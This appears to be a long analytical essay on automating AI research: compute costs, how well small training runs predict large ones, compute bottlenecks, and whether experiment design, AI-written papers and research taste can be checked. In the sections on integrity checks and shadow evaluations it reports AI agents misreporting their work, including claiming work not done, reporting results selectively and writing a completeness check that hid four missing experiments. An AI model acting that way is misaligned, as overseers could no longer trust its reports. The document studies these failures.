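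Training a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak rate, finishes in a little over 5 hours. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take the same chip 500 years, but 16,000 such chips would need about 11 days. Real runs take longer, because chips fail and the team has to restart from a saved copy.

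The costs in this table assume a price of $2 per chip-hour, and the entries for kernels and tests are estimates.

| Work | Check | Latency | Cost of one verdict | Verdicts at once on 16,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Compare outputs and time it | Seconds | About a cent | 16,000 |
| Research code | Run its tests | Minutes | Cents | 16,000 or more |
| Recipe, small model | Train 124 million parameters | 5 hours | $10 | 16,000 |
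| Recipe, full size | Train 70 billion parameters | 11 days | $9 million | 1 |
| Research direction | See what comes of it | Months or years | Salaries and all the runs | Depends on the number of teams |

An experimental design has no row of its own because it can't be judged by its result until the run it specifies has finished. For research directions, even a narrow question can take years to settle. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model.

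### Buying speed with more chips

The large run costs about 850,000 times as much as the small one but takes only 53 times as long, because thousands of chips share the work. Splitting the small run across eight chips would cut it to about 40 minutes at roughly the same cost. Adding chips can shorten a run only up to a point, because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. The steps therefore have to happen in order, and the chips have to exchange results at every step.

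Wei's distinction between speed and scalability matters for how a team can search. In the 11 days of the large run, the same 16,000 chips could instead finish about 850,000 small runs. But a result can't influence runs that have already started. In 90 days, a team that waits 5 hours for each verdict can react to about 400 results one after another, while a team that waits 11 days can react to seven or eight. The longer wait makes little difference to a hyperparameter sweep, where the team can choose every setting in advance, but it seriously handicaps a search like ASI-Arch, where each proposal builds on earlier winners.

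Parallel work can also shorten a whole project. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. That much work would take one agent 33 days, or ten agents in parallel 80 hours. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and checking for transfer takes much larger runs.

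### How well small runs predict large ones

The most common way to get a faster verdict is to train a smaller model and assume that larger models would give the same ranking. Magnusson and colleagues tested this assumption for the choice of training data. They trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and ranked the collections by the models' accuracy on ten benchmarks. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that ranked higher with the small models also ranked higher with the 1-billion-parameter models.

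Results from the small models, at 150 million parameters, predicted the right winner about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small run takes about 2% of the compute of a large one, so a verdict that would take 17 days on one chip with large runs takes about nine hours with small ones.

If scores and true quality follow bell curves, an accuracy of 80% on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 between them. By the selection formula given earlier, the top scorer of 25 collections would be about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, compared with 2.0 for a perfect ranking. This doesn't mean an 80% chance of finding the best collection, but it is good enough for many decisions, especially if the team retests the top few at a larger size.

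How well this works depends heavily on the benchmark. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used many of the same models to find out why. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as how much one model's score varies across the last few saved copies of a training run, both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often small models' scores identified the right winner, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure did so alone.

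A better metric can raise this ratio without more training. Small models fail nearly all hard mathematics problems, so their accuracy is almost no help in telling which is better. Heineman's team instead measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised the share of correct decisions from 51% to 90%. On the average of all 30 benchmarks, the improvement was smaller, from 77.0% to 83.7%. Magnusson and colleagues report that, with metrics of this kind, several benchmarks become more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the large run's compute. That would take two and a half minutes on one fully used chip, though very small models rarely use a chip fully.

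Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps after reading the steps before them. Their best measure ranked the 25 collections as well as ordinary benchmark accuracy did with roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

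Hyperparameters can upset these rankings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a well-known collection with a version from which more duplicates had gone. A slight increase in the learning rate changed which of the two was better, even at the same model size. In their simplified account, one update with learning rate η changes the validation loss by about

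−η · a + ½ · η² · b

where a measures how well the training data points the model towards the validation data, and b measures curvature. Suppose one collection has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 2. The first lowers the loss more at η = 0.01, but the second does at η = 0.2.

Wang's team therefore recommends training small models with a tiny learning rate, where *a* determines the ranking. Across 23 data recipes, this raised the rank correlation between the small models and 1-billion-parameter models above 0.95, even though the team had tuned each large model separately. Magnusson's team set hyperparameters by a fixed rule at each size, so its 80% figure may not apply to a company that tunes its large runs.

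Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues tried random settings and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. With 16 random tries, the chance of finding at least one such setting is about 73% for the smaller model and over 99% for the larger. Lourie's team needed 256 settings per size before the small models accurately showed how loss falls with scale. Each run at 4 million parameters takes less than an hour on one chip, so a team with 256 chips could test all 256 settings at that size within an hour.

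Results from small runs, even careful ones, may not hold for larger models. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating a data set 36 times was better than repeating it 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) warns that rankings of algorithms at 3 billion parameters or fewer don't predict rankings at 7 billion. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that carried its settings over to a larger image model and rechecked them only when a person prompted it. Several were wrong for the new model, though the data set had also changed, so size may not have been the cause. A program could easily record which model and data set each finding was tested on and schedule a retest.

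### Stopping early and extrapolating

Teams can also stop bad runs early. Suppose a team trains 16 candidates for a sixteenth of a full run, continues the better half to an eighth, and keeps halving the number of candidates and doubling the training length until one candidate finishes. The total compute equals three full runs instead of 16. This mainly saves money, because the winner still takes as long to train, but it can also save time if the team is short of chips.

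Two studies compared training data using early results. Magnusson and colleagues found that partly finished runs predicted which data would win as well as finished runs of smaller models did with the same compute. Heineman's team found that averaging a model's recent scores made early decisions more accurate at almost any stopping point. Early stopping is riskier when comparing optimizers, because their loss curves can cross late in training.

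Extrapolation fits a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as models and data grow, to runs at several sizes, then uses it to predict the loss at a size nobody has trained. Magnusson's team tried eight versions, and none picked the better recipe more accurately than a ranking at a single size that used the same compute, even though extrapolation should help when one recipe starts behind but improves faster.

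Noise is probably part of the reason. Suppose the team measures each recipe once at two sizes, the second with ten times the compute of the first, and extends a straight line to a model with another hundred times the compute. The predicted loss is

3 · L₂ − 2 · L₁

where L₁ and L₂ are the two measured losses. If each has a standard deviation of 0.004 between seeds, the predicted difference between two recipes has a standard deviation of about 0.020. Comparing them directly at the second size gives only 0.006. The direct comparison is less noisy, but it relies on the ranking staying the same. Lourie and colleagues, who are more optimistic about small experiments than most, also find that extrapolation compounds small errors. They recommend using small runs to learn how a design behaves as it grows, and not to rely on an exact forecast. In this way they found that putting normalization before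 each block works better as models get larger, which agrees with what the field eventually settled on.

### When only some steps get faster

A project usually mixes fast verdicts with slow ones. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up only part of the work. If a share f of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, of which the team spends seven on code, kernels and analysis and three waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 weeks, a speedup of 2.7. Even if that part took no time at all, the project would still take three weeks, so the speedup can't exceed 3.3.

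Waiting for runs now takes up 81% of the project, up from 30%, so shortening them matters much more. Halving the wait would cut the 3.7-week project by 41%, compared with 15% for the original ten-week project. A different step can also become the bottleneck, as Anthropic reports happened with human code review once Claude was writing much of the code.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the team keeps doing the same work. In practice, researchers write code for one experiment while another is running, so some of the waiting doesn't delay them. They can also change the project, for example by replacing one three-week run with many short ones.

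### Is compute the limit?

The people who run these experiments have tended to see compute as the main constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most said that the running time of experiments would then be the main limit. They guessed that 900 times as much labour would make AI progress only 2 to 20 times faster, though they expected larger gains for small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time. This is weak evidence, from five people in the interviewers' own networks in March 2024, but Anthropic's more recent essay also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on how fast a company can run experiments and how many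 it can run at once.

Economists use a formula that makes the disagreement more precise. If K is compute and L is labour, both set to 1 today, the pace of progress is

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on compute and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1. For any negative ρ, unlimited labour with fixed compute can raise the pace only to α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5, the limit is 2 times today's pace at ρ = −1, 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and about 1,000 times at ρ = −0.1. At zero or above there is no limit.

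Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, higher than most estimates from other industries. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, make them smaller and stop them sooner. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and more efficient algorithms don't increase their number. Forethought answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years without progress slowing. This suggests that such experiments aren't a strict limit, but the companies also hired many more researchers and bought far more chips in those years, so it's hard to say how much faster progress would have been without the shortage.

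*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports the same side with a thought experiment about a company with today's compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many more, faster researchers to make much more. I don't think the second expectation follows from the first.

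With ρ = −1 and α = 0.5, a tenfold cut in labour makes progress 5.5 times slower, but a tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times faster.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If it is above 1, labour can make up for a lack of compute, and if it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured compute by the amount of calculation, and −0.10 when they measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is not statistically different from zero.

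The two results differ because calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. We can't tell from the data which measure is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this assumption on one report about OpenAI in 2024, and acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

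Their second model includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute is as informative as a full-scale one, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed factor doesn't change their conclusion, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolation would weaken the bottleneck. The data-selection results are encouraging about extrapolation, but the largest models in *DataDecide* used only about a ten-thousandth of the compute of the 70-billion-parameter run. Repeating the study at that size would take 25 such runs, or about $220 million at $2 per chip-hour, not counting repeats with new seeds.

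## Can experiment design and the interpretation of results be checked without a human?

A full-size run that costs $9 million is wasted if its design can't answer the team's question, and a well-designed run can still lead the team to a wrong conclusion. A program can check parts of both steps. For the recipe with the shorter attention window, the parts divide roughly like this:

| Step | A program can check | Someone has to judge |
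|---|---|---|
| Design | Whether any validation text is also in the training data | Whether the validation text resembles the text the team cares about |
| Design | Whether there are enough seeds to detect a gain of a given size | How small a gain is worth detecting |
| Design | Whether the plan covers every combination of the two changes | Whether these are the right changes to separate |
| Interpretation | Whether the logs show 800 chip-hours for the run that the paper names | Whether 800 hours on a small model supports a claim about large ones |
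| Interpretation | Whether both recipes got the same number of tuning trials | What else could explain the saving |
| Interpretation | Whether the paper mentions every run | Whether the saving is worth the worse results on long documents |

The program's checks all compare things that somebody has already written down, such as a plan and a list of runs.

The team shortened the window and changed how the model marks each token's position, so there are four possible recipes. Suppose it ran only three. The old recipe took 1,000 chip-hours, the shorter window alone took 850, and both changes together took 800. The shorter window seems to account for 150 of the 200 hours saved, but the new position marking alone would have saved 180 if that run had taken 820.

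A program can easily detect missing experiment runs. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for AI agents, the agent reads 150 experiment logs, works out which configurations are missing and decides whether the gaps amount to cherry-picking. The list of missing runs has a right answer, but whether the gaps amount to cherry-picking depends on why the runs are missing. A team that ran out of compute leaves the same gap as one that skipped a run because it expected a bad result.

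### Matching a paper to its records

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks how often AI-written papers pass such checks. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, mainly in physics, chemistry and materials science. They also said what a successful follow-up would need to show. A language model turned their answers into rubrics, which the scientists then edited. Nine AI agents wrote a paper on each follow-up, and GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, code and logs.

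Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity conditions and none met all the conditions for success. The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). The grading is strict because a paper fails if it misses any one condition. GPT-6 Astra's papers met 98% of the individual integrity conditions, but only 11 of the 15 met all of them.

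Most of the wrong numbers were real values reported in the wrong place, not fabrications. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 211 results from these papers back to the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. In 47 of the 53, the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

This makes it nearly useless to check a claim by searching the logs for its number. Suppose the team's paper gives an average loss of 2.994 over three seeds, when 2.994 is really the loss of the best seed. A program that searches the logs for 2.994 will find it and accept the claim. In Alfaqeeh's samples, a search like this accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

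Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the search with ten nearby decoys, such as 2.992 and 2.996, and certifies the number only if it fits better than all of them. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certificates. But the checker certifies only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest are also correct, so a missing certificate is little evidence that a result is wrong. The checker also skips whole numbers, because they are mostly counts and dates, so it would never check the team's figure of 800 chip-hours.

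A language model given the same evidence recognized nearly all the supported numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Verdicts also depend on which model does the grading. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers for integrity, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6.

All of this requires access to the research records. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two automated research systems and found that both favoured experiments with good test scores when choosing what to report. A language model checking for this and similar flaws was right 51% of the time when it was given only the paper, and 74% of the time when it was also given the logs and code.

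A program can sometimes check whether an agent has understood its own result. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight attempts at the NanoGPT speedrun. Of the results that agents read as improvements, later experiments built on 91%, but only 16% beat the best result so far in that attempt. Some agents may have meant an improvement over an earlier version rather than the best one, in which case they misread fewer results than the 16% figure suggests. Karpathy's autoresearch avoids the problem by using the measured loss to decide whether to keep a change.

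### What else could explain the result?

Results are harder to interpret when the claim is about causes. Researchers often switch off a single attention head (one of several units that carry out attention in parallel in a layer), see the model get worse at some task, and conclude that the head helps with that task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that this conclusion needs three further checks. The code must remove what the researcher thinks it removes. The performance measure must be able to rise or fall. Switching off comparable heads must reduce performance less, as measured on data that wasn't used to choose the head.

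Five heads passed the comparison with other heads, but the evidence that they mattered specifically for the target task, and not also for an unrelated arithmetic task, was weak. Randomly chosen heads would show as large a difference between the two tasks about 8% of the time in the main run and 27% in a repeat.

As with the rival explanations for a lower loss, a program can run all of these controls once somebody has thought of them, but it can't check whether the list is complete.

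Reporting only one of several sound analyses can mislead readers. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) replays coding agents on the same analysis to detect and correct for selective choices. Two AI models judged up to 99.5% of the replayed analyses methodologically sound. Even if those judgments are right, a review of methods can miss selective reporting. If twenty sound ways of analyzing a team's runs gave savings between 5% and 20%, a paper that reported only the 20% would pass.

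### Two shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tried to judge whole studies with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The question in one was whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was about how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data, such as TabPFN, becomes less accurate on new data whose correct answers nobody knows yet. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day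 extension), $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate credit for graphics chips.

The persona paper scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and the TabPFN paper scored 1 out of 6, a strong reject. Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve of the study's collaborators was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

The reviewers mostly objected to matters of judgment. In the persona study, the agent picked the traits by hand. It then trained the model on text typical of a trait and measured success partly by counting words typical of that trait, which is close to circular. In the TabPFN study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the study, called this "proof by example". A program could have confirmed that each signal failed, just as it could confirm that four shorter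 attention windows failed, but neither result would show that untested signals or windows would fail too.

From the logs, Kirgis's team identified five failure modes:

1. *Poor judgment of what a publishable result needs.* The agents dropped hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data.
2. *Uncreative responses to flaws in the design.* When an idea failed, they moved to a narrower claim instead of building a stronger test.
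3. *Too little backtracking.* The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches in fourteen hours and never changed course after that, although it had about 110 hours left.
4. *Poor awareness of resources.* Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.
5. *Instruction drift.* The agents gradually stopped following their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

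An unspent budget and a tenth page are easy for a program to detect. The other three failures are not.

Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, but the same model failed the integrity conditions on all 15 papers in Lee's benchmark. The results are compatible because Lee and colleagues count any mismatch between a paper and its records as a failure, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results.

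A rerun of the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in similar ways. This agent did improve on the earlier result by finding a real data set of the kind it needed. But it spent most of its $3,000 trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose, and the money ran out in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and were coauthors of the evaluation. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A software fault reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, though the agent with more resets didn't fail differently from the other. I think the low scores are still credible, because the reviewers gave specific reasons that others can check.

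Newer models have narrowed the gap on Lee's benchmark. GPT-6 Astra met at least 90% of the scientists' success conditions on 4 of its 15 papers, while Opus 4.8 did so on none.

### Finding a fault and repairing it

Each agent in the shadow evaluations could send its draft to outside reviewing tools and to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised, including the hand-picked traits.

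The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, partly because the reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones and the agents gave them similar weight. But Lee and colleagues saw the same behaviour without outside reviewers. They read the logs of 64 attempts and found 34 in which the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement, then reported the shortfall in the paper or carried on with a worse solution.

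Detecting a fault and repairing it are evidently different abilities. Suppose a reviewer tells the team that its validation texts are too short to show whether the new window harms long documents. The team can make the paper more honest in a minute by adding a sentence that admits this. Repairing the study means finding longer texts, training both recipes again, and perhaps giving up the main claim. A check that only looks for a statement of limitations would pass the paper whether the team repaired the study or just added the sentence.

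Agents also miss faults. Lee's team found overly lenient self-checking in 58 of the 64 attempts. In one, an agent based on Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its launch script, then wrote a completeness check that compared the runs with the script's list instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though the four experiments were missing.

It's also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

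### How reliable is human review?

The usual human check on design and interpretation is peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent peer review is by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on

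2 · 0.227 · (1 − 0.227) ≈ 35%

of them. Both times, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were ones the other turned down. Agreement was worse at the top. In 2021 the committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, modelled each 2014 review score as the sum of the paper's shared quality, the reviewer's general leniency, and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation that remained after they removed leniency. Scores correlated significantly with citation counts seven years later for rejected papers, but not for accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The lack of a significant correlation among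 accepted papers may be partly a statistical effect, because their scores are all fairly high and so vary less.

Human decisions are therefore a noisy standard for judging an automatic reviewer. An automatic reviewer that matched 77% of a committee's decisions would agree with that committee as often as a second human committee did in 2021.

The same noise makes it hard to learn much from the acceptance of an AI-written paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a system from Sakana AI that wrote a paper for a workshop at ICLR, another machine learning conference. Reviewers gave the paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. Sakana submitted three papers, and only this one scored above the acceptance threshold. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted to the main programme of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, but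 people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Luo and colleagues also note that human experts had to approve Zochi's work at three points.

A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. In the 2021 experiment, when one committee rejected a paper, there was a 14.9% chance that the other accepted it. If a developer submitted ten papers that each had that chance, at least one would be accepted about 80% of the time. Sakana disclosed its failures, but readers often won't know how many papers a company submitted.

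Reviewers also don't normally check that the experiments took place. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) presents two invented but plausible tables of results and asks readers which is real. It argues for tamper-proof records made while an experiment runs. These records would show that a number came from a real run, but not that the run was a good test.

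### AI reviewers compared with experts

The best direct comparison comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, and at least as good as the lowest-rated human's on 73.4%. The AI reviewers' comments were more often about significant issues than the humans' were, but less often correct. The extra errors may be acceptable to an author who can recognize them, but an agent that acts on every objection would waste experiments on the mistaken ones.

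*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference produced AI reviews for less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organizers preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These responses may differ from the finding about incorrect comments because the survey measured people's impressions, while the 45 scientists assessed the comments one by one.

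*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real astrophysics papers to test AI reviewers without relying on opinions. Several AI systems found similar shares of the errors but not the same ones, and the correlations between their detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. Combining reviewers should therefore catch more errors, though it would also produce more mistaken objections. If two systems each catch half the errors and their detections have a correlation of 0.27, as for two of the best systems, together they catch about 68%.

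Planted errors work well for faults that everyone recognizes, such as a wrong number or a false citation. A badly chosen experiment is much harder to plant, because experts may not agree that it is a fault.

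## Can the choice of a research direction be scored?

No program can look up whether the team was right to work on training compute, because the team carried out only one of the projects open to it and nobody knows what the others would have achieved. The result of that one project is imperfect evidence about the direction, since it also depends on luck and on whether the code was correct.

Researchers who want to score such choices therefore replace the missing answer with something they can observe.

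| Substitute | What counts as the right choice | What a high score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | The proposal that experienced researchers prefer | The model can stand in for those researchers |
| Hindsight | The step that looks better once the session is over | The model avoids some mistakes that people made |
| Benchmark results | The method that scored higher | The model can pick a method for a fixed goal |
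| Ratings after execution | The idea that led to the better finished project | The model can pick ideas that work out in practice |
| Citations | The paper that other researchers cited more | The model can predict what a field will take up |

### Do experts agree with each other?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark from Anthropic that tests whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One proposal is to study whether an AI system can more easily attack the monitoring software around it when it can observe that software, for example through response delays. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs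 and revised their scores.

The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time. Afterward, agreement was 49% across all the revised judgments but 68% among those in which a researcher reported strong confidence, so discussion alone didn't produce the rise. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons were confident judgments, which gives the 68% a margin of error of at least 11 points.

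For a choice between two proposals, 53% is barely better than tossing a coin. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that each researcher independently recognizes it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 53% when q is 0.62 and 68% when q is 0.80. On this reading, a right answer exists but a single researcher often misses it. However, the same 53% could arise if neither proposal were better and the researchers simply had different priorities. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these two cases.

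Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the disagreements in the discussion transcripts by cause. In 37% of them, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing, was unsure how far it had to answer the question, or didn't know about earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty, and the remaining 19% had other causes. Clearer writing could remove much of the first group, and experiments could in principle settle the second. More information might not change the third, because those disagreements were over what to value.

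In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to learn these differences between researchers. Their system scores each proposal on six shared criteria, including novelty and generality, and learns how a particular researcher weighs them. Suppose proposal A scores 2 points higher than B on novelty and 1.5 points lower on generality. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.7 and generality 0.3 will prefer A by 0.95, while one with the opposite weights will prefer B by 0.45. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals, and some preferred opposite proposals in the same pair. A model that learned every researcher's weights could predict what each would choose, but a laboratory would still have to decide whose preferences to follow.

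### What the TASTE scores show

The benchmark keeps a pair only if the researcher who labeled it was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. It also allows each proposal in at most ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs.

Baig's team estimates human agreement on the pairs of proposals at 77%. For each proposal, the team draws the score of a random researcher from the other discussion pair, and the proposal with the higher score wins. A direct comparison, in which one other researcher scored both proposals, was possible for only 50 of the pairs and gave 83%. Neither figure describes ordinary decisions, because the rules removed the close calls, which are most of what a manager with five good finalists faces. The labels also contain errors. By the simple model above, 77% agreement corresponds to a q of about 0.87, so a model that always picked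 the better proposal would score about 87%.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, which is only just distinguishable from guessing with 92 pairs. And if 19 models guessed at random on 92 independent pairs, the best would score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its accuracy rose with more reasoning effort, from 48% to 60% on this test and from 46% to 58% on a version where it scored one proposal at a time.

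Part of the model's difficulty came from the form of the test. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the 60%, the model was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Removing the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

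A better score on TASTE would show that a model can predict which proposals these ten researchers prefer, which could save experts a lot of reading. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the score wouldn't show whether the preferred ones lead to better research.

### Judging a step with hindsight

Anthropic uses hindsight to test how well Claude proposes next steps in research. A Claude that knows how a research session ended compares another Claude's proposal with the researcher's choice. The company selected 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. The judge preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the proposal from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

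These figures overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because the test used only moments when people went wrong. Anthropic acknowledges this, and a footnote reports a control test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, in which the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If there were no ties, a model that was preferred 64% of the time over poor choices and 20% of the time over strong ones would beat the researcher more often than not only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were poor.

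Anthropic's control test for bias in the judge rules out a general preference for whatever Claude writes, but the judge could still be giving too much weight to outcomes. It has the information that the researcher's step led to a detour, but not what the model's step would have led to, so almost any alternative may look better. When the researcher's step worked, the same bias would count against the alternative. Both the 64% and the 20% could therefore come partly from hindsight.

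The improvement from 51% to 64% is harder to explain this way, since every model faced the same 129 moments. Some of it could be luck, because each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. Still, it is reasonable evidence that newer models are better at recovering from a bad position partway through an investigation. Researchers make many such decisions on most days, but choosing which investigation to start is a different decision, and its outcome takes much longer to learn.

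Hindsight can also be used in training. Fan and colleagues describe a system in which a "teacher" model uses later papers and citations to correct the scoring rules of a "student" model that is given only the proposal. For example, if the student scored a proposal too highly for unsupported claims of novelty, the teacher can tighten the rule on novelty. The system rejects any revision that reveals the outcome, and keeps the others only if they improve predictions on proposals held back from training.

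### Predicting which idea will win

When two ideas share a goal, comparing their benchmark results is a more objective substitute. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that a single paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. A model reads a description of each method, without results, and predicts which one won on more benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety rules.

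The team trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search papers published before June 2024. It correctly predicted the winner for 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included at least one newer idea. According to the team, untrained models, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. But a prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the same idea after the two descriptions swapped places. The untrained GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% under this rule. If it gave consistent answers for 80% of the pairs, it was right on about 65% of those.

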